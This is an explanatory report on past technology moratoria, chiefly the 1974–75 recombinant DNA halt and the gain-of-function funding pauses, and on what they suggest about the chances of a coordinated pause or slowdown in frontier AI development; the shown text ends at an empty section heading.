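# Historical Technology Moratoria and the Probability of a Coordinated AI Pause

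## What is a technology moratorium, and what would count as a coordinated AI pause?

A technology moratorium is a temporary halt to researching, testing or deploying a technology. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and governments have halted nuclear test explosions, some kinds of genetic engineering, experiments on dangerous viruses and attempts to clone humans, for varying periods. Calls to do the same for advanced AI date from 2023 at the latest. They gained weight in September 2026, when the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. It is unclear whether a halt will follow, and earlier moratoria provide some of the little evidence available.

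### Kinds of halt

People use the words "halt", "moratorium" and "ban" loosely. In this report, a halt is any deliberate stop to research, testing or deployment of a technology, whatever its legal form. A moratorium is a halt intended to be temporary, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) places the moratorium between consent and prohibition, because the activity may afterwards resume freely, resume under controls or stop for good.

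A funding pause withholds public money but leaves privately funded work legal. Voluntary restraint depends on a promise by the researchers or companies themselves. The United States tried both in 1997. Within days of the published report on Dolly, the sheep cloned from an adult's cell, President Clinton cut off federal money for attempts to clone human beings in the same way and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to study the matter. Because the funding rule did not cover private laboratories, he also asked the country's biomedical researchers to hold off until the commission had finished. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, backed that request in a letter, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*.

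According to Herzog and Parson, a moratorium is meaningful only if its scope, the actors involved and the conditions for ending it are settled. Scope varies widely. The US moratorium on direct-ascent anti-satellite tests covers test shots at satellites but lets the country keep the missiles. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, cites it as a step that could later grow into a binding agreement. Herzog and Parson also collected eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention to cool the planet. All of them covered full deployment, and some were worded vaguely enough to include computer models.

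A group may impose a moratorium on itself, or an outside authority may impose one on others. A group that binds itself often has only persuasion to make its members comply, whereas a government can use law or money.

Whether a moratorium amounts to a ban depends on how it is set to end. It can run to a fixed date, as in the five-year halt to heritable gene editing that a group of scientists and ethicists proposed in 2019, which The Conversation's *CRISPR gene editing* distinguishes from a permanent ban. It can also run until some condition is met or until its members vote to stop. If the conditions are too demanding or too vague for anyone to meet, the moratorium is a ban in practice. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to the debate on solar geoengineering, classes the old moratorium on germ-line gene therapy this way. This may be deliberate. An analysis on the legal site Just Security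 points out that people who want to prevent a technology's use have a strong incentive to make a moratorium hard to undo, while those who want room for research will prefer a short fixed term. A moratorium on AI "until it is safe" could last two years or fifty, depending on who judges safety and by what test.

The label "moratorium" is also a poor guide to whether a halt exists, and searching for the word will miss some halts. In an interview quoted by The Hastings Center, the biologist David Baltimore, who chaired the first two international summits on human gene editing, said their statements had consciously avoided the word because people associate it with "very firm rules".

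### Coordinated pause, unilateral pause and pacing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A coordinated AI pause is an agreement by at least two leading AI developers or states to stop or sharply limit frontier AI development, for a time or until a condition holds. The agreement could be a treaty or a pair of public promises. A unilateral pause is a halt by one company or state that does not depend on others joining. A US law ordering every American developer to stop would be a unilateral pause, because one state would make the decision.

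The distinction matters because a unilateral pause gains little time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes two forms of unilateral pause. A developer can "burn a lead", slowing down only for as long as it stays ahead, or it can drop out of the race and leave the remaining developers to create the danger it was worried about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing to restrain other countries, the next actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These gaps may have changed since 2025.

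Pacing, a term AI company leaders took up in 2026, means slowing frontier development without stopping it. The term spread after *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive adopted it two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies would not halt model training but would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human help. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argued for a slowdown.

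Dean W. Ball, who signed the employees' statement, wrote that he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). If pacing means this, AI progress could speed up and still count as paced, provided it would otherwise have sped up more. Support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause.

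Not everyone separates a pause from pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear in a given jurisdiction, and lists a full pause as one way to do it. The boundary is also blurry, because a severe enough slowdown looks much like a stop. A workable rule is to call a limit pacing, rather than a pause, if developers still produce more capable frontier models under it, but later than they otherwise would have.

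### A short domestic pause and a long international halt

Two published proposals show how wide the range is. AI Futures Project drafted its plan in about a week in early August 2026, in response to the employees' statement. Its simplest option is a temporary US government order to stop improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, that is, running existing models for outside customers, and to leave any other chips idle. Companies would keep their revenue, and inspectors could check compliance fairly easily. The group concedes that developers could still stockpile training data for when the order ended, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

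This pause has no fixed length. The group sees it as a stopgap until the government can set rules under which training may resume, such as a requirement to use at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable. The group thinks the government could already impose a pause with little setup time, and that it would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal from would be less advanced. As drafted, the pause is unilateral, and it would become part of a coordinated one only if another leading state agreed to match it.

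Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, propose a much larger pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The rules would depend mainly on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the upper limit. Any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

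The proposal would also restrict research, a step it describes as controversial and normally a bad idea, because a limit on computing power alone would weaken as algorithms improve. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, so a training run small enough to need no permission could then match one that was illegal at the start.

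The coalition would lift the restrictions once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Suggested tests include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Tests this demanding raise the worry that the moratorium could become a ban in practice. The authors respond that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that an agreement built to last decades can end early. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also fall short.

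Carlsmith is sceptical of longer pauses. About 0.75% of people die each year, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds a yearly reduction of that size easy to believe for the first few years, but harder to believe for decades. He also doubts that a single pause is the right approach, and would prefer standing rules requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability.

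The two plans can also be carried out in sequence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a short pause by the United States, which would use its lead to negotiate an international pause. Accepting the disadvantage of stopping first would serve as proof of its good faith. According to the paper, China would have to take part from the beginning if the US lead is small.

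### Why the probability matters

Some safety research is useful only if a pause gives it time to finish. Suppose a research programme needs five years and dangerous systems are two years away. Without a pause, the results arrive too late to matter, so the programme's expected value is roughly its value if completed in time multiplied by the chance of a pause lasting at least three years. A funder who puts that chance at one in ten should value the work ten times as highly as a funder who puts it at one in a hundred. The same reasoning applies to verification tools, which parties would use to check that others are keeping to a pause, although good tools might also make an agreement more likely.

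Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would not have been worthwhile, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of that time about the risks of stronger ones. He believes that now, with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Whether countries pause also depends on what they expect their rivals to do. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if the more careful one rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly. The more careful country has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush. If it expects restraint, rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, so it may well prefer to hold back. Underestimating the chance of a pause could therefore make a race more likely.

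### Base rates, and the four usual cases

One way to estimate the chance of a coordinated AI pause is to look at how often similar things have happened. A commuter who wonders whether her train will be late might start from 20%, because it was late on 12 of the last 60 weekdays. Those 60 weekdays are her reference class, the set of past cases she judges similar enough to today, and 20% is the base rate, how often the outcome occurred within that class. If it is snowing today, she could instead use the five snowy days, when the train was late four times. Those days resemble today more closely, but an 80% rate based on five cases is unreliable. The same trade-off arises with AI. "Technologies that someone wanted to halt" is a large and very mixed class, while "technologies that rival powers both wanted for military and commercial reasons" is a closer match but has few members.

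Discussions usually focus on four cases: recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species; gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other pathogens new abilities; nuclear testing; and heritable gene editing, which makes changes to human DNA that later generations inherit. These cases are well documented and cover most of the ways a halt can work. Scientists limited their own recombinant DNA research, the US government withheld funding from gain-of-function research, and military rivals stopped testing nuclear bombs. Laws and professional norms in many countries restrain heritable gene editing. Barnett and Scher instead use the treaties against biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and concede that no historical analogy is perfect.

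All four are halts that happened, which makes them a poor basis for a base rate, because a base rate must also count proposed halts that never happened. Herzog and Parson also limited their twelve cases to halts that happened. They included recombinant DNA, nuclear testing and gain-of-function research, but left out the moratorium on heritable editing with CRISPR, then a new gene-editing tool, because it was still only a proposal in 2016.

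## What did the 1974–75 recombinant DNA moratorium stop, and why did it end?

In July 1974, eleven biologists working in the United States asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of genetic experiment until researchers better understood the dangers. No one is known to have refused. The halt lasted about seven months, until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions. Aidinoff and Kaiser write in *We've Been Here Before* that people still routinely hail the meeting as the best example of scientists governing risky research. The two historians think this leaves out most of the story, because much of the regulation came later and involved non-scientists.

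### The tumour-virus experiment

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses one enzyme to cut DNA from different sources at a particular sequence and another to join the pieces. If one piece is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, the researcher can put the joined molecule into a bacterium and let the bacterium multiply. Every cell in the resulting colony carries the foreign gene. If the cells can read the gene, they make whatever it codes for, such as a hormone.

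In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to copy the genes of a monkey virus called SV40 in this way. Berg's group wanted to find out how the virus causes tumours in some animals. Mertz planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes could escape and spread among people. He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg later told Discover magazine that he was annoyed at first and told the caller to go to hell, but then decided he couldn't know that the experiment was completely safe.

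Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz gave up the project and that Berg suspended the whole line of work that winter. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, which made joining two pieces far easier. She used it to build the SV40 molecules, then destroyed them in a steriliser instead of putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used her technique on bacterial plasmids. They had it working by March 1973 and eventually won the patents. Berg's unilateral halt had stopped one experiment in one laboratory, while other researchers continued to develop the technique.

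Berg also organised a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 on the safety of tumour-virus research. Francis Black of Yale argued against caution there, saying that even five or ten deaths "might be a small price for the number of lives that would be saved". Around the same time, Berg had his staff's blood tested. All had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, but none had fallen ill.

### From a conference vote to a worldwide request

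Boyer announced at the June 1973 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Most of those attending voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The meeting's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked for a study committee, and for guidelines if the committee thought them necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

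The Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile the experiments were becoming more ambitious. By October 1973 John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, had worked with Boyer and Cohen to copy frog DNA in bacteria, and told Berg only afterwards. Other scientists were writing to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg was "really shocked" that some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. In April 1974 he gathered a small group of colleagues at MIT. David Baltimore, who attended, recalled that "the simple scenarios that you could write down on paper were frightening enough".

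The group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared that July in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making ability that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading.

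Most work in the field could continue. Scientists could still join animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, as Morrow had done with frog DNA, although the signatories wanted them to weigh such plans carefully because animal cells might contain hidden tumour viruses. Scientists could also build plasmids carrying combinations of antibiotic resistance that already existed in nature.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

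### Why scientists complied

Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists objected to the halt but that it was "universally observed". But the letter set up no inspections or penalties, so the evidence for full compliance is participants' memories and the lack of any known breach.

Full compliance is still plausible, because the field was small and its leaders had signed. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that he and Boyer used. Anyone attempting a forbidden experiment might well have had to ask one of them for materials. News of the recommendations also spread quickly. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that Daniel Nathans, another signatory, previewed them at a workshop in Belgium two months before publication, and the audience generally agreed with them.

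American researchers' heavy dependence on NIH funding probably helped the moratorium hold too. The signatories had just asked the NIH director to write the rules, and scientists who defied the moratorium risked offending the people who would judge their next grant applications. The promised meeting also meant that the wait would probably last months rather than years.

The commercial stakes were low but rising. No one had yet put the technique to practical use, but in May 1974 *The New York Times* had described how bacteria might produce insulin for diabetics. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's behalf that November, during a halt that both men had signed. The application broke no rule, because the halt covered only experiments, but it looked bad. In a letter quoted by Yi, Stanford's licensing manager described the concern about seeking a patent while telling other scientists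 to "go slow". Berg worried that news of it would derail the safety discussions. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and a halt still in force then would have been much harder to maintain.

Some Europeans already suspected the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, a council member of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), reported one colleague's view that the Americans had created a "closed shop" by obtaining the first interesting results and then keeping everyone else out while they explored them. Weissmann did not say whether he agreed. EMBO nevertheless helped sponsor the Asilomar conference.

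An earlier attempt at voluntary restraint shows how easily the request could have failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, though they could continue the research. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that some refused and that he could not enforce the plan. When American papers on fission later stopped appearing, Soviet physicists took their absence as evidence of a weapons project and pressed their own government to act.

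### What Asilomar decided

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from 15 other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Baltimore opened by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique.

The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with suitable safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment to match the estimated risk:

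- Minimal risk required the ordinary practices of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench.
- Low risk added limits on who could enter, safety cabinets for work likely to produce airborne droplets, and a ban on drawing liquids up a pipette by mouth.
- Moderate risk called for gloves and for air pressure low enough that air would flow into the laboratory rather than out. Researchers also had to use bacteria and plasmids with little ability to multiply elsewhere.
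- High risk required airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of waste and exhaust air.

The conference lifted some of the restrictions but also added new ones.

| Experiment | Berg letter, 1974 | Berg and colleagues, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria toxin genes | Defer, if they lack such genes | Defer |
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Moderate or high containment for bacteria that infect people |
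| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Moderate containment, usually with weakened bacteria |
| Joining DNA from warm-blooded animals to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Moderate containment, with weakened bacteria |
| Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Not singled out | Defer |
| Growing more than ten litres of bacteria that can make a harmful product | Not singled out | Defer |

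The participants felt able to resume because they expected to be able to contain the hazards, although they had learned little about them in seven months. Berg and Singer concede that there were few data to support a scientific judgement, and some prominent participants opposed the outcome. But the letter had offered two conditions for resuming, and the conference relied on the one that did not require knowing how large the risk was. Scientists had realised that they could breed bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory, which, according to the summary statement, should make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". These strains were still under development, so much of the tumour-virus work was now permitted but had to wait until they were ready.

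### From promises to conditions on grants

The conference had no authority over anyone, so its organisers could only urge scientists to follow the statement until governments wrote their own rules. NIH took sixteen months to write its rules. Its committee produced a draft in July 1975, and most of those who wrote in about it called it too lax. The committee then went through three competing versions line by line, voting on each item.

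NIH released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as stated in NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, and applied to NIH's own laboratories and to anyone with an NIH grant or contract. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone receiving federal money. Companies using their own money were free to ignore them. Clinton tried to close the same gap in 1997 with a voluntary request.

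Scientists followed the written rules less closely than they had apparently followed the voluntary halt. By 1977 several laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene. Yi reports that Axel Ullrich, a young UCSF researcher, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His laboratory discovered the error on 4 February but kept studying the bacteria before eventually destroying them. The university investigated only after rumours spread. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

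The guidelines dealt with natural DNA, which might contain unknown and dangerous fragments. Boyer legally avoided the strictest requirements by hiring chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, and Genentech had bacteria producing insulin by September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar, someone else might have done this first.

### The halt in Cambridge

On the day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held an evening public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the work, and a local newspaper had reported on the dispute. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, according to *Current Opinion*, published by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People.

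The council also set up a review board of local residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None had experience in biology research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. The council extended the halt for another three months while the board worked. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, in *The Harvard Crimson*, reported that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked for 90 more days in January 1977 but got only 30.

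The board concluded that research should go ahead with more safeguards than NIH required. The council unanimously passed an ordinance to that effect in early February. It set up a city biohazards committee and provided for regular laboratory inspections. The Cambridge halt had lasted seven months, about as long as the scientists' own moratorium. Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and several other cities held similar debates. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the Cambridge process with building public trust, and note that the city soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

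### Relaxing the rules

NIH began to loosen its guidelines in 1978, partly for scientific reasons. Researchers had come to agree that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. They had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to make anything from a natural animal gene.

Competition also mattered. In late 1977 French authorities approved an experiment on virus DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, while American rules required the highest level of containment. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, presented the European case at NIH's hearings that December, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. The next month, virologists from both continents met in England and concluded that copying virus DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous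 than handling the virus itself. NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978. The revised guidelines also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

EMBO had been testing the risk directly, using DNA from a mouse virus. The results, available by 1980, were reassuring because none of the recombinant molecules infected mouse cells as readily as the virus's own DNA. By then, as Cassata and de Chadarevian show, EMBO had spent more than two years pressing for weaker rules, partly because it feared that European scientists would fall behind. European governments had paid for a high-risk laboratory in Heidelberg, which was soon obsolete. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States were unregulated.

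### How much of a success was it?

The absence of a disaster is little evidence that the halt worked, since a disaster was unlikely anyway. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done "literally millions" of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and that those who had seen no risk were right. The best case for the halt is that it was a precaution that disrupted little research when nobody could be sure of the risk. It delayed a few lines of research by months, or somewhat longer where researchers had to wait for weakened bacteria, and left most of the field free to continue.

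Critics object less to the delay than to who made the decisions. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Yi argues that asking NIH for oversight greatly strengthened scientists' control over gene cloning, because the agency largely followed expert advice. Cohen also campaigned against legislation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to public distrust later.

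Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethics deliberately, because time was short and the applications seemed remote. They count the absence of restrictive national legislation as one of the benefits. The Cambridge board's decision partly supports them, since residents with no stake in the research heard the opposing arguments and also decided that it should continue. But the board also demanded safeguards that the scientists had not proposed. Neither outcome settles Signer's question about who should decide.

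The decision to exclude military uses looks worse in hindsight. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. The Soviet Union joined the treaty while secretly expanding its own weapons programme. Its scientists later engineered plague and anthrax bacteria to resist antibiotics, which is close to what Berg's group had asked scientists not to do. It is unclear whether any of them attempted a forbidden experiment during the seven-month halt, when the technique was still very new. Either way, the claim that the halt was "universally observed" can apply only to scientists who worked in the open.

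These disagreements had not been settled when about 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. In his welcome address, reported in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos said that some people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsibility, others as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation. Civil society groups took the last view and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves in an open statement, which GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) published during the meeting.

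The 2025 meeting had a much wider agenda than the 1975 one. It covered biological weapons, the use of AI in biotechnology, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and "mirror life", meaning cells built from mirror images of natural molecules. The questions about mirror life included whether to ban the research or find a responsible way to do it, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The 2025 meeting ended with 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology, AI and biosecurity, compared with one set of safety recommendations in 1975, according to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026). The tools for altering genes are now cheap and people all over the world have them, which a Michigan Public report (2025) gave as a reason to doubt that anyone could repeat the original.

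## What did pausing gain-of-function research achieve?

The first two of three halts to gain-of-function research delayed some projects and gave officials time to write rules for reviewing others, but they did little to settle whether the research was worth its risks. The 1974 letter had asked scientists not to begin certain experiments, whereas influenza researchers announced the first of these halts in January 2012, after two teams had already done the experiments that caused the alarm. In the second, the US government withheld money for some gain-of-function work from October 2014 to December 2017. In the third, it has withheld money for a much wider range of this work since 2025.

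### The ferret experiments

The U.S. Government (2014) used "gain of function" broadly to mean giving an organism a new ability, which biologists do routinely. The dispute is about the small part of this work in which researchers make a dangerous pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that using the same term for both confused American policy for a decade.

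The controversy began with H5N1, a bird flu virus. Few people were known to have caught it, probably from infected birds, but more than half of them had died. The virus did not spread from person to person, but health officials worried that it might evolve to do so. In 2011 it emerged that two teams had altered the virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other.

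Supporters of gain-of-function research argue that it lets scientists study dangerous viruses before they might evolve naturally. Suppose two samples of H5N1 each carry a different new mutation. A virus with both could arise in the wild. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* explained that virologists could build that virus first to learn whether it survives, how deadly it is and whether it spreads. Critics replied that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory and start the pandemic that scientists hoped to prevent, and that published details could help someone cause one deliberately.

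US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research open to misuse, to review the two papers before publication. The board could not block them. On its advice, the government asked *Science* and *Nature* in December 2011 to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012 the board changed its mind, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of a revised version of one paper, and 12–6 for the other.

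### The voluntary moratorium of 2012

During that argument, the lead authors and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would do no research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. All other work on H5N1 could continue. The researchers did not offer to delay publishing the two studies, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report at the time from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

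The letter was more defensive than the one Paul Berg's group wrote in 1974. The flu researchers wrote that they needed to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research" and that governments needed time to respond. They defended the safety of their work throughout and never suggested they might give it up.

The researchers extended the pause well beyond 60 days. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that it had gone on long enough. Governments had had time to act by then, but they disagreed about how much containment the work needed. A Dutch advisory commission still considered the enhanced level-3 containment at Fouchier's laboratory adequate, while Canada's public health agency had decided that viruses able to spread efficiently between people required level 4, the highest.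 In January 2013, a year after the first letter, forty researchers declared the moratorium over. According to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, they said its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

The scientists whose experiments were on hold thus decided when to resume them. Still, the delay was useful to the US government, which had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic pathogen. NIH presented draft rules to flu researchers at a workshop in December 2012, and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), issued them in February 2013. The rules required officials above the funding agency to review any proposal to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. A proposal had to meet seven criteria. For example, the scientists had to show that no safer method could answer the same question and that the virus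 could evolve naturally.

Epstein thinks the last of these was the most important. If a virus would never arise in nature, preparing for it has little value, and the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it. HHS extended the rules to another bird flu virus, H7N9, in August 2013.

### The accidents of 2014

The next halt followed laboratory accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research. In 2014 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, two of the country's most respected laboratory systems, reported a series of safety failures. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria instead of killed ones. Someone found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. A deadly H5N1 strain had contaminated samples of a much milder bird flu. At the same time, an Ebola epidemic was showing what a lethal contagious virus could do, according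 to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

The accidents made it harder to believe that laboratories handling enhanced viruses would avoid mistakes, though none of the accidents involved such a virus. Scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that the work was safe and essential. It also argued that nobody could weigh the risks and benefits accurately, because the results are often unexpected.

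The White House announced its funding pause on 17 October 2014. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gave the accidents as the reason. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the pause surprised many researchers and left some unsure what they were supposed to do.

### The funding pause, 2014–2017

The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Agencies could not release new money for projects that might reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Scientists could still study natural strains if the tests were unlikely to enhance them. The head of a funding agency could make an exception if the work was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein points out that the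 word "urgently" should have excluded any project that could wait for the new policy.

In practice, exceptions were common. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, told reporters that the pause had stopped 21 studies and that 10 of them later received funding through case-by-case exemptions. The other 11 stayed on hold. BuzzFeed News reported in *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* that one exempt project aimed to adapt the MERS virus to infect mice more readily. This was presumably so that scientists could study the disease in a common laboratory animal. Either officials interpreted the exception broadly or the pause had covered much work that worried few people.

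The government planned to have a new policy within a year. U.S. Government (2014) guidance allowed six months for the NSABB and the National Academies to deliberate and three more to write the policy, but each stage took about nineteen months. The Academies held meetings in December 2014 and March 2016. A private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered a risk-benefit study of about 1,000 pages in April 2016, and the NSABB made its recommendations in May. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, and HHS took until December to turn it into working rules. These delays extended the pause because it was to last until the new policy existed.

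On 19 December 2017, HHS published its framework and NIH lifted the funding pause (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The framework applied to any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", so it could cover research on airborne Ebola as well as flu. Its eight criteria included requirements that independent experts find the research scientifically sound, that the laboratory be able to do it safely and respond quickly to accidents, and that the work be ethically justifiable. The scientists also had to show that no equally effective and less risky method existed. An HHS panel would review each proposal before NIH could fund it.

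Critics thought some of the criteria were too easy to meet. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, said that a proposal to find out whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets would always pass the test about safer methods, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that question with certainty. He added that the answer is not very useful, because every strain in nature is different. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the risks had only to be "justified" by the benefits, with no explicit requirement that the benefits be larger. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security approved of the review process but told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that he would have liked to see it working before the pause ended.

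### Private money and foreign laboratories

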